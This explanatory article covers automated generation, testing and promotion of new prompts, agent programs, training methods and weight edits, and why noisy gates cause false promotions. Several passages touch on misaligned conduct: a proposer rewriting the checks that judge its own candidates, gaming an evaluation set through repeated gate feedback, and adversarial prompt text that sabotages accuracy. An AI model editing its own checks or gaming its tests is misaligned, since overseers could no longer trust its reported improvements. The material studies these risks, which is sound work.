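# Automated candidate generation and promotion in AI development

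## What a candidate is and how it gets deployed

Automated candidate generation is the use of AI systems to propose new versions of AI systems. A proposal, or candidate, can be a reworded prompt, a new model architecture, a different rule for choosing which model answers a request, or a rewritten reward for training. Promotion is the decision to replace the version in use with a candidate, or to move the candidate to the next stage towards replacing it. YouTube already uses language-model agents to propose changes to the model that ranks videos on its watch page, according to *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026). *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that do similar work on a large search-ranking model.

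### One change from start to finish

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant made up of a language model and a page-long prompt, with instructions on how to greet customers, when to look up an order and when to hand over to a person. The prompt is in its fourteenth version, and customers complain that the assistant makes mistakes with returns.

A second language model reads forty of the failed conversations and writes twenty new versions of the prompt. A script runs these and version 14 on the same 200 old customer questions, for which the shop's staff had already written down the right answers. Version 14 gets 158 right, and the best rewrite gets 168. The shop decided in advance that a new prompt must get at least six more questions right than the current one and must never promise a refund outside the returns policy. The rewrite meets both conditions, so the script moves it to a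 one-week trial in which 5% of customers talk to the assistant with the new prompt while everyone else keeps version 14.

Fewer of the customers in the trial write in again about the same problem. The head of support then reads the new prompt line by line, along with thirty conversations from the trial, and approves it. An engineer switches all customers to the new prompt and labels it version 15. She logs both prompts, the name of the model that wrote the new one, the forty conversations it read, the scores, the trial figures, and who approved the change and when. A month later someone notices that version 15 gives Norwegian customers the wrong return deadline. The engineer switches back to version 14 the same afternoon.

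OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial for developers, builds a similar loop. Its assistant summarises about seventy sections of a sample document of the kind that drug companies file with regulators. Four automatic graders score each summary. The first checks that the summary keeps chemical names, the second checks that its length stays near 100 words, and the third measures how similar it is to its source. The fourth is a language model with a written marking scheme. A model keeps rewriting the prompt until the combined score reaches a target, for example 0.8. If ten attempts fail, engineers get an alert. A version that reaches the target becomes the baseline for the next round.

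The shop compares each new prompt with the one in use, whereas the tutorial sets a fixed minimum score. Used alone, a minimum of 0.8 would let a version that scores 0.82 replace one that scores 0.9.

### The terms

A *candidate* is a specific proposed version of a prompt, model, route, policy or agent program that could replace the one in use. A route here is a rule that decides which model or tool handles a request, and a policy is a rule or learned function that maps a situation to an action. A candidate must be a text or file that a computer could run as it is, so a goal such as "make the assistant better at returns" does not qualify.

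The *incumbent* is the version in use, which candidates are compared against. In the shop example, it is version 14. The *proposer* is the system that generates candidates, here the second language model. For language-model agents, proposers mostly edit the *harness* (the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model) rather than the model's weights (the numbers set by training). OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* also counts validation checks as part of the harness. Under that definition, a proposer allowed to edit the whole harness could rewrite the checks used to test its own candidates.

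A *promotion rule* is the stated condition a candidate must meet to be promoted. The shop's rule was six more right answers and no improper refunds. A *gate* is the procedure that applies the rule and returns accept or reject. The *evaluation set* is the fixed set of tasks on which the gate compares the candidate with the incumbent, in this case the 200 questions.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, put the gate's effect into a single formula. Let A be the gate's answer in a given round, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Then:

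- if A = 1, the candidate becomes the incumbent for the next round;
- if A = 0, the old incumbent stays.

Refusing a candidate therefore loses nothing but the effort of testing it, while a wrong acceptance also affects later rounds, because the next candidate only has to beat the last one accepted. Gao and colleagues call a gate *greedy* if it accepts any candidate whose measured score exceeds the incumbent's. In the shop, a greedy gate would have accepted a prompt with 159 right answers.

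The measured score comes from a sample of tasks. Gao and colleagues define the true score as the average over all the tasks the system could meet and over the randomness in its answers, so the two scores can differ. A *false promotion* occurs when a gate accepts a candidate that is actually no better than the incumbent on the property tested. This statistical problem gets worse as the number of candidates grows.

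*Review* means that someone judges a candidate and can refuse it for reasons that nobody wrote down beforehand. *Rollback* means restoring an earlier version after a promotion. *Lineage* is the record of which earlier versions, data, tests and decisions a deployed version came from.

### Promotion and deployment, gate and review

Deployment means putting a version into service, so that it handles real requests. Promotion is the decision to move a version to a further stage, which may fall well short of full service. The shop's prompt was promoted twice, first to a live experiment on 5% of customers and then to all customers. Other promotions don't expose a version to any users. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, the manual for a commercial system that stores models, warns that a version filed under "prod" does not necessarily serve production traffic. A report that a system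 "promoted 200 candidates" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the stage they were promoted to.

The tools also keep the two separate. MLflow, an open-source registry for models, numbers each version and links it to the training run that produced it. A team can tag a version as pending or approved. Separately, it can assign the name "champion" to one version, and the software that serves customers loads whichever version has that name. An engineer deploys version 15 by moving the name from 14 to 15, and rolls back by moving it back to 14. MLflow uses "lineage" to mean the link between a version and its training run, which is narrower than the sense above. The shop could use that link to find out where version 15 came from, but not why the head of support approved it.

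A gate also differs from a review. The team sets a gate's rules before the candidates arrive, so the same scores always lead to the same decision, whoever runs it, while a reviewer can use anything she knows. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a credit-scoring system for small businesses in Malaysia, uses a gate followed by a review. The bank retrains rival models on recent data and runs them in parallel with the model in use. When a rival consistently does better, the system notifies designated bank officers, who review the results and promote it. The automatic comparison determines which models the officers review but cannot put one into production. In *MLE Agents*, people similarly keep control of the objective, the direction of the search, the review of the final model and the online experiment.

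Some of the literature treats human review as part of the gate. *Position* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an essay on systems that improve themselves after deployment, describes a gate that uses either automated checks or a person's judgment. The two are interchangeable in a formula, since either can return 1 or 0, but in practice they fail in different ways. A script can check five hundred candidates overnight, but it will miss a bad sentence that no test covers. A careful reader would catch that sentence in the first prompt of the day but, after tiring, might well miss it in the fortieth.

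The language-model grader in OpenAI's tutorial is a gate, even though it reads a summary and makes something like a judgment about it. Its instructions are fixed, it returns a number, and a summary passes at 0.85. It cannot reject a version for reasons outside its marking scheme.

### Candidates and ordinary training

Training also changes a model, often millions of times. Each step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples, and no one compares the model after each step with the one before it. A candidate, by contrast, is discrete, so a team can store it, number it, run it next to the incumbent and reject it. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe an update as a conditional decision, proposed and then committed or rejected, whereas a fixed pipeline has only unconditional steps.

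Their example is an agent that reads a cloud platform's logs and computes response times. When a logging update renames a field, the agent starts to fail. Engineers could retrain the model on the new logs, but that affects all of the model's behaviour to fix a small local problem, and may damage skills it already had. Or a proposer can write a short adapter function for the new format, together with tests, and the gate accepts the function only if the tests pass. The adapter is a candidate, and rejecting it leaves the rest of the agent unchanged.

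A team that saved its old weights can reload them, so *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in treating text edits as reversible and weight changes as something nobody can precisely roll back. But the team cannot easily remove one bad lesson from the middle of a training run and keep the others. It therefore makes sense to treat the finished set of weights as the candidate, not each training step.

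A recommender's owners might retrain it every night with the same code and architecture but one more day of clicks. If the pipeline automatically replaces yesterday's model file with the new one, the new file is not a candidate, because no person or process could have rejected it. If the pipeline first compares the two files and keeps yesterday's when the new one does worse, the new file is a candidate, yesterday's is the incumbent, and the comparison is the gate. This is true even though a fixed schedule triggers the retraining. *PDx* (2025), a system that predicts loan defaults for a digital lender, has such a gate. Every month it retrains its models on newly available data and tests them against last month's winner on a common set of recent loans held back from training. The best model goes into service for the following month.

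If a language model proposes changing the nightly recommender's training recipe to use a new loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce), that proposal is a candidate under either pipeline, provided someone can reject it. Accepting it also means accepting in advance every nightly model that the new recipe will produce.

### Where the practice came from

Consumer lenders have long tested new strategies on real customers alongside the one in use. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, dates TRIAD, its software for managing credit accounts, to the mid-1980s. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* calls the current lending strategy the "champion". A "challenger" differs from it by one change, such as a lower threshold for accepting applicants. Both run at once, with the challenger on under 10% of traffic to limit the damage if it performs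 badly. If the challenger clearly performs better, it becomes the champion.

FICO sells this software and so has reason to praise it, but the FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes the same arrangement. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the FDIC's manual for examiners with text from March 2007, describes banks testing challenger strategies on a portion of accounts while the champion is used on the rest. It adds that many large banks use TRIAD or something similar, and that smaller banks may lack the money or infrastructure to do so.

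The automatic proposer came from machine learning. A hyperparameter is a setting that an engineer picks before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each learning step. Hyperparameter search tries many combinations and keeps the one that scores best. Automated machine learning, for which *RecHarness* (2026) cites work going back to 2013, extended this search to a model's architecture, again choosing among options that people had listed. These methods cannot redesign a loss function or write a new kind of layer that isn't on the list. *AutoSOTA* (2026) calls this the "closed-world assumption".

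### What changed when language models began to propose

A language model can edit the program itself, as in *autoresearch*, a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that many later systems copy. According to *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), the agent in autoresearch repeatedly changes the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, reads its score on validation text, and then commits or reverts the change.

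Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, used this project to compare classical search algorithms with language models. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the script for the classical algorithms to tune. In other runs, a language model could edit the script freely. Each method had three runs of 24 hours on one graphics processor, and the code-editing agents completed roughly 300 trials per run. The score was bits per byte, which measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better. The original script scored about 0.991.

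| Proposer | Best score (mean of three runs) |
|---|---|
| Free code editing, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters | 0.9814 |
| Free code editing, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| Best classical search (TPE), 14-item menu | 0.9768 |
| Classical search combined with Claude Opus 4.6, same menu | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the stronger model, free to go beyond the menu, falls short of classical search. But the gap is 0.0002, and repeated runs of either method vary by about ten times as much, so the result looks more like a tie. The best result came from a hybrid in which a language model saw the classical algorithm's internal state and made about 30% of the proposals. These experiments used a very small model, a task whose menu was already good, and the language models of early 2026.

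The wider space was useful in *MLE Agents*, where several of the changes that agents found were architectural ideas the team had never tried. The online test showed a 0.23% rise in search volume. The company was reporting on its own system, but it tested the system on real users.

Free editing also makes candidates harder to check, because someone has to read an edited script, which isn't necessary for a new learning rate. The script may also fail to run. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models that Ferreira and colleagues tried, failed to produce valid code in 87 to 94% of its attempts at free editing.

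Once a proposer is set up, each additional candidate takes a model call and a test, so if the test is quick, little limits the number of candidates. Karpathy claimed, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that a swarm of agents can optimise any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Many metrics don't meet this condition. For example, it takes a year to find out whether customers are still with the shop next year, so the agents would work on a *proxy metric*, a quick and easy measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters.

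When people wrote the challengers, there were usually few enough for a bank to consider each one, which is no longer possible at 300 a day. How can a promotion rule separate a real improvement from the luckiest of several hundred tries? What review does a candidate still need before deployment, when nobody can read them all? And what does the team have to record so that, if version 15 gives a customer in Norway the wrong deadline, someone can find the edit that caused the error, the test that failed to catch it and the person who approved it?

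## How systems generate new prompts, models, routes and policies

How hard a candidate is to test and read depends on what its proposer can change. In the shop example, the proposer wrote a page of English. Other proposers produce an edited program, a recipe for training a model or a new set of weights.

### Prompts

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the prompts of a system made up of one or more language-model calls, without changing the models' weights. It builds on earlier systems in which a language model writes prompts, such as OPRO. GEPA gives the model that writes the prompts a written account of what went wrong on each task as well as a score, and it maintains a pool of prompts to work from.

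GEPA improves prompts in rounds. One system used to test it answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The system searches once, has a model summarise the results, and uses another model call to write the query for a second search. The original prompt for that last call was one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

1. It picks a set of prompts from its pool, which at first holds only the original set, and picks one of the model calls to work on.
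2. It runs the system on three training questions and keeps the traces, meaning each step's input, output and reasoning.
3. A scoring function returns a number for each answer and, where it can, a comment. For the Wikipedia questions, the comment lists the relevant articles that the search has yet to find.
4. A language model reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments, works out which instructions led to the failures, and writes a new prompt.
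5. GEPA runs the same three questions again. Unless the score goes up, it discards the new prompt.
6. A prompt that passes joins the pool, and GEPA runs it on a larger validation set (300 questions in this case), which serves only for choosing between prompts.

When the run budget is used up, GEPA returns the set of prompts with the best validation average. The fifth step is a greedy check on only three questions, so a prompt will often pass by luck, but passing only adds it to the pool.

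The finished prompt for the second search is about a page long. It instructs the model to look for what the first search missed and not to paraphrase the question. It also gives examples, such as searching for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" when the summary covers the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region. Anyone can read the prompt, and a careful reader might suspect that the Madeira example came from a training question and wonder whether it helps with anything else. But because the original prompt was one line, comparing the two versions means reading the whole new page.

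GEPA chooses which prompt to rewrite by comparing scores on individual validation questions. A prompt is eligible if it has the highest score so far on at least one question, unless another prompt does at least as well on every question and better on some. GEPA then picks an eligible prompt at random, favouring those that lead on many questions. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore be picked if it alone solves some rare type of question. On four tasks with a small open model, Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score from 48.84 to 61.28. Always rewriting the prompt with the best average raised it only to 54.89, because the search found one good strategy early and failed to improve it during the rest of the run.

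GEPA can also merge two members of the pool that have a common ancestor. If one line of descent improved the prompt for the summary and the other improved the prompt for the second search, the merged version takes both improvements. Where both lines changed the same prompt, it takes the one from the parent with the better score. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six tasks from 65.22 to 66.36, but it hurt Qwen3 8B. On a test of following precise instructions, Qwen's merged prompts scored 28.23, while the original, unimproved prompts had scored 36.90. GEPA had picked the merged prompts because they had the best validation average, but the test contained new kinds of instruction. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merges, which they had not tuned for the smaller model.

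Without merging, GEPA raised Qwen's average over the six tasks from 45.23 to 54.85. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.91 and used 24,000 runs per task, compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA. GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, 38 to 32. The GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 for all six tasks. GEPA used most of its runs to validate prompts rather than to learn how to write them.

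Reading a prompt may not reveal its effect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for additions that made a model worse while leaving the task description intact. The winning prompt mentioned that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. A reviewer would notice this trivia at once and probably think it harmless. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the answer.

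### Agent programs

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts from a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files.

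In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature, and edits its own code to add it. The new agent first attempts ten programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it gets fifty more. When the benchmark is SWE-bench, which uses tasks from real Python projects, the strongest agents get another 140. The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it did worse than its parent.

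A single proposal changes a few files. One proposal let the editing tool show a range of lines and replace a piece of text, where the old tool had to rewrite the whole file. Another made the agent try each task several times and had a second model pick the best attempt. A programmer can review edits like these as they would a colleague's, but the final agent is built from a chain of edits in which later ones depend on earlier ones.

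The archive has no incumbent during the search, so new agents don't replace old ones. The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two agents that had scored below their own parents, and a gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected both. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, progress was slower because one bad edit made the next improvement harder.

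Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench tasks the agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The full set gives the fairer figure, because the search had chosen the agent for its score on those 50 tasks. The edits also helped when Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

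Later systems have changed parts of this loop. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search with a score for a family of related agents, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### Programs that edit their own proposer

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve next, and the agents could not change it. The design also relied on the fact that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing its own code, which is not true of an agent that gets better at judging research papers.

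*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project by Meta and several universities, dropped both restrictions. A hyperagent is one editable program with two parts. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent is a proposer, so each candidate includes a new proposer.

The Decoder's article *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes some of the edits, including code the meta agents wrote to track scores across generations and keep notes for their successors. According to one note, generation 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, generation 64 was more balanced but less accurate, and the next version should combine the two. A person can read the note and the code that stores it, but predicting how the note will affect a candidate twenty generations later is much harder.

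The table gives median test scores over five runs.

| Task | First agent | Best hyperagent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (full Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307, original Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630, an existing reviewing agent |
| Writing reward functions for a robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348, the default reward function |

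Part of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 came from learning to format answers, because the first agent scored zero for using the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to the paper and robot tasks, where it scored 0.590 and 0.348 respectively. The hyperagents' medians were higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. On these two tasks, letting the program edit its proposer worked about as well as having people rewrite the proposer for each new task, and it saves people a good deal of work.

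Another test transferred hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Their meta agents, now frozen, produced a gain of 0.630 within 50 rounds, while the original meta agent produced none. The starting agent had again scored zero because of its format, which inflates the gain but doesn't explain why only the experienced meta agents got past the format problem.

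Even hyperagents had limits in the main experiments. They could not change how the system chose parents or how it scored them.

### Models: from a menu to a written method

An algorithm can search for a model's architecture among options that engineers have listed. Each proposal is a combination of settings, which the algorithm chooses using the scores so far. A proposal might differ from the incumbent by having 24 layers instead of 12.

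An agent that writes training code has no such list. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. For each one, they had to invent a way of training a small open model to behave better. The ten included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), leaking private information and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

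Four agents first survey the published research. Then five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent reads the survey and the results so far and ranks a few ideas. Before it sees any results for the best idea, it must write up that idea as a short paper with its motivation, data and training settings. A monitoring model compares the paper with the code and checks that the method does not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. The code then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks.

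For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which rewards methods that help on all of them. With shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.43, and if any share is zero, so is the mean. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

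The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then gave 28 researchers with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not see a result and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so probably includes some luck. The scoring also hurt the researchers, since an idea that left even one benchmark unimproved got zero, however much it helped on the others. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed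 the capability check and scored above zero. The experiment does show that agents can supply many workable methods at a cost of about $4 an hour per agent.

Many of the methods were similar. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work. Chen and colleagues also gave the agents human ideas to start from, but this did not improve the results.

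In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a model closer to a commercial product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and its best data set brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72%.

The agent has to supply a paper and code for each of these methods, so a person can read them, but the company would deploy the weights that the code produces. The company therefore has to rely on benchmarks to detect whatever the paper doesn't explain, and many alignment questions have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe model.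 Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training step. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a place to run Python code. The software blocked every ordinary training method. In each session the model could run itself up to 20 times, either to compare its answers with and without an edit or to look at its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each word.

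A typical proposal weakens one direction in those hidden states. If W is a matrix of weights that writes into the hidden state, and u is a direction the model has picked, a helper function replaces W with

W − α u uᵀ W

where α is the fraction to remove. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the matrix no longer writes anything along u. The formula is short and the model states its reasons, so the edit is easy to read as code. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that people can read and undo the edits "like a commit", a recorded change to software. But reading the code does not tell anyone what else the model used that direction for.

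The gains were small and uneven. In the first version of the experiment, the model's edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In the second version, the software also tested each edit once on practice problems that the model could not see, and then let the model submit or withdraw it. Over eight sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The three brought gains of about 0.5, 4 and 6.6 points, though the smallest could easily be chance.

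Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. This is partly due to the order of the sessions. Each session started from the original weights, and any submitted edit replaced the model in use, so an edit had to beat the original model but not the one it replaced. If the eighth session had come first, the second session's edit would have replaced a model at 63.8% with one at 61.3%.

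It is also not clear that the model got better at mathematics. The marking counts an answer as wrong if the model runs out of space before finishing it, which happened less often after the edits. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times. A related experiment at MIT supports this doubt. According to The Rio Times, whose newsroom is automated, GPT-6 Astra edited a small model's weights and stopped it from repeating itself endlessly, but could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

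Smaller versions of Qwen did badly. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edits, the 4-billion version withdrew all of its edits, and the 9-billion version submitted one that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The preprint covers one family of models, and The Rio Times found no independent replication ten days after the preprint appeared.

### Routes

A new route can be a single line that a reader understands immediately. In the shop, a proposer could read a month of conversations, find that the cheap model often gets gift card refunds wrong, and suggest sending every message that mentions a gift card to a larger model. Testing the change takes a little more work, because the shop's records show only how the cheap model answered those messages. The gate would have to run the same messages through the larger model and count the extra right answers and the extra cost.

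A proposer can suggest such a rule only if it can edit the part of the system that contains it. Agrawal and colleagues describe an AI system as a set of model calls plus the control flow, the code that determines when each call runs. GEPA edits only the prompts, so it cannot change a route written into the control flow, but an agent that edits its whole program could.

GEPA has been used to optimize prompts for privacy-conscious delegation, a task similar to routing. A trusted model removes the private details from a user's question, sends the rewritten question to a more powerful but untrusted model, and uses the reply to write the final answer. The route stays fixed, while GEPA rewrites the prompts that control how much of the question the untrusted model receives. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the score rose from 78.57 to 94.47.

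That score combines the quality of the answers with the amount of private information leaked. A candidate prompt could in principle raise its score by answering better while leaking slightly more, and a gate that checked only the total would accept it. Rollback would restore the old prompt the same day but would not get the leaked details back from the other company.

### Policies

A policy can be a written procedure. The hyperagents that judged papers produced one that takes a paper and returns accept or reject. Early versions mostly instructed the model to behave like a rigorous reviewer. Later ones used several stages with checklists and explicit decision rules, so a reader can trace which rule led to a rejection. When one version accepted 94% of papers, the meta agent detected the imbalance in the results and corrected it, The Decoder reports.

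Other policies are produced by training, for which the proposer writes the reward. In the robot task, a hyperagent reads a description of what a four-legged robot should do and writes a reward function, which is code that gives the robot points for its movements. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy in a simulator to collect as many points as possible, and the gate scores the robot's performance. A reward function that doesn't compile fails immediately.

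During the search, the robot had to walk forward. For the final test, the agents had to write a reward function that would get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible. Reward functions from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often produced a robot that stood tall and still, while those from the hyperagents nearly always produced one that jumped, which gets its body higher. An engineer can read both reward functions in a few minutes but would probably have to train the robot to find out which one makes it jump.

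### How the kinds compare

| Candidate | Can a person read the difference? | Cost of one test | Reach of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, in plain language | Three tasks, then up to 300 (GEPA) | One model call in one system |
| Route | Yes, often a single rule | Old requests, run through both models | The requests that match the rule |
| Agent program | Yes, for a programmer | 10 to 200 coding tasks (Darwin Gödel Machine) | All the agent's work, and any agents built from it |
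| Written policy | Yes | Up to 100 past cases (hyperagents) | Every case it decides |
| Reward function | The code, but not the trained policy | Up to six training runs in a simulator (hyperagents) | Everything the trained policy does |
| Training method | The method, but not the new weights | About 30 minutes of training, then benchmarks (Chen and colleagues) | Everything the model does |
| Direct edit to weights | The code, but hardly its effects | Thousands of long answers (Fan and colleagues) | Everything the model does |

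Lin and colleagues, who argue for agents that keep improving after deployment, call updates to weights "opaque and difficult to govern" and prefer separate edits to tools and text. The experiments support them on how far a mistake can spread. A bad prompt for the second Wikipedia search spoils that search, whereas one edit to the weights of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model left it unable to solve a single problem. Chen and colleagues checked only three general abilities, so damage from a training method could also go unnoticed.

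The difference in readability is less clear-cut than Lin and colleagues suggest. An edit to the weights can be one line of algebra, and a few sentences about honey and dolphins can ruin a model's performance at mathematics. The kinds of candidate differ mainly in whether the company deploys the text that a reviewer reads, as it does with a prompt, a route or a written policy. When the candidate is a reward function or a training method, the company instead deploys the model it produces, so the decision rests mostly on tests, and each test costs more.

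The time a test takes also affects whether a person can read every candidate. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about four hours to produce and test each new agent, so a programmer could just about read them all. Prompts take far less time to test, so nobody could read them as fast as a system produces them.

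## Why testing more candidates produces more false promotions

When prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, the gate has to decide alone, and the simplest gate is the greedy one. If s(c) is the true score of a version c and ŝ(c) its measured score, a greedy gate promotes a candidate c′ over the incumbent c whenever

ŝ(c′) > ŝ(c)

A promotion is false if s(c′) ≤ s(c), so promoting an equally good candidate is also an error. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes the greedy rule as nearly universal among self-modifying agents, and compares such an agent to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one data set and keeps whatever looks significant.

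### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a candidate and the incumbent are equally good, and both are tested on 100 tasks. On 80 tasks, they are both right or both wrong. On the other 20, exactly one of them is right, and which one is a fair coin toss each time. The candidate scores higher if it is right on at least 11 of those 20. The probability of a 10–10 tie is about 18%, and the remaining 82% splits evenly between the two versions, so the candidate scores higher about 41% of the time.

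A greedy gate therefore promotes a candidate with no advantage about 40% of the time. A candidate whose true accuracy is two points below the incumbent's wins each of the 20 tasks with probability 0.45 and still passes about 25% of the time.

If the proposer writes eight candidates, all exactly as good as the incumbent, the chance that none of them scores higher is 0.59 to the eighth power, or about 1%, so at least one beats the incumbent about 99% of the time. On average, the best of the eight wins about 13 of its 20 tasks and loses 7, an apparent gain of about 6 points. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, a code-editing agent got through roughly 300 candidates in a day. With that many, luck alone would give the best one an apparent gain of about 12 points.

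These figures assume that the candidates' luck is independent, which is rarely quite true. All eight are compared with the same incumbent, so if it happened to do badly on these 100 tasks, they all look better than they are. Rewrites from the same proposer also tend to resemble each other. If all eight gave identical answers, the chance that any of them beat the incumbent would stay at 41%. Real cases fall somewhere between 41% and 99%.

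The support shop tested 20 rewrites on 200 questions and required at least six more right answers than version 14. If the versions differ at the same rate as above, on 40 of the 200 questions, an equally good rewrite clears that margin about 21% of the time. The best of 20 independent rewrites would get nearly 12 more questions right by luck alone, and the one the shop promoted got 10 more. The offline test was therefore weak evidence, and most of the evidence for version 15 came from the trial on real customers.

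### Selection, repetition and reuse

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three sources. One is selection within a round, as with the eight candidates, because picking the highest of several noisy scores partly selects for luck.

Repeated testing also produces false promotions. Even if a proposer offers only one candidate per round, each round is another chance to promote a candidate by mistake. If the gate uses 100 new tasks each round and no candidate is better than the incumbent, ten rounds produce about four false promotions.

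The last is adaptive dependence, which arises when the proposer uses results from an evaluation set to write new candidates that the gate then tests on the same set. Take a test of 100 yes/no questions and a candidate that answers at random, so it gets about 50 right. Each round, the proposer changes the answer to one question, and the gate returns only "accept" or "reject". After 100 rounds the candidate has a perfect score, although it is no better at any other question. The gate's decisions revealed each answer, even though the proposer had no direct access to them.

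Using fresh questions in every round would stop this proposer from gaining by correcting its answer to a particular question, such as question 37, because that question would not be used again. It would not solve the other two problems. The best of eight candidates would still win partly by luck, and each extra round would still add another chance of promoting a candidate by mistake. Standard statistical corrections address both problems by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Sun and colleagues point out that these corrections assume nobody used the evaluation set to choose the candidates, so they don't cover reuse.

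Reusing the same tasks also makes it harder to replace a prompt that was promoted by luck. Suppose a prompt gained 6 points by chance and was promoted. On the same 100 tasks it keeps those 6 points, and a later candidate that is truly 3 points better will probably lose to it. On new tasks, the lucky prompt would fall back to its true level. But new tasks need new answers, which means more work for the shop's staff, and ZayxShawn notes that self-modifying agents rarely have a steady supply of new tasks with answers.

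### AlphaGo Zero's gate

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, had a much stricter gate. The program learned by playing against itself. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. DeepMind chose this margin to avoid promoting networks because of noise. If the two networks are equally strong and each game is an independent coin toss, the new network gets the 221 wins it needs about 2% of the time. Under a greedy gate, it would pass 48% of the time.

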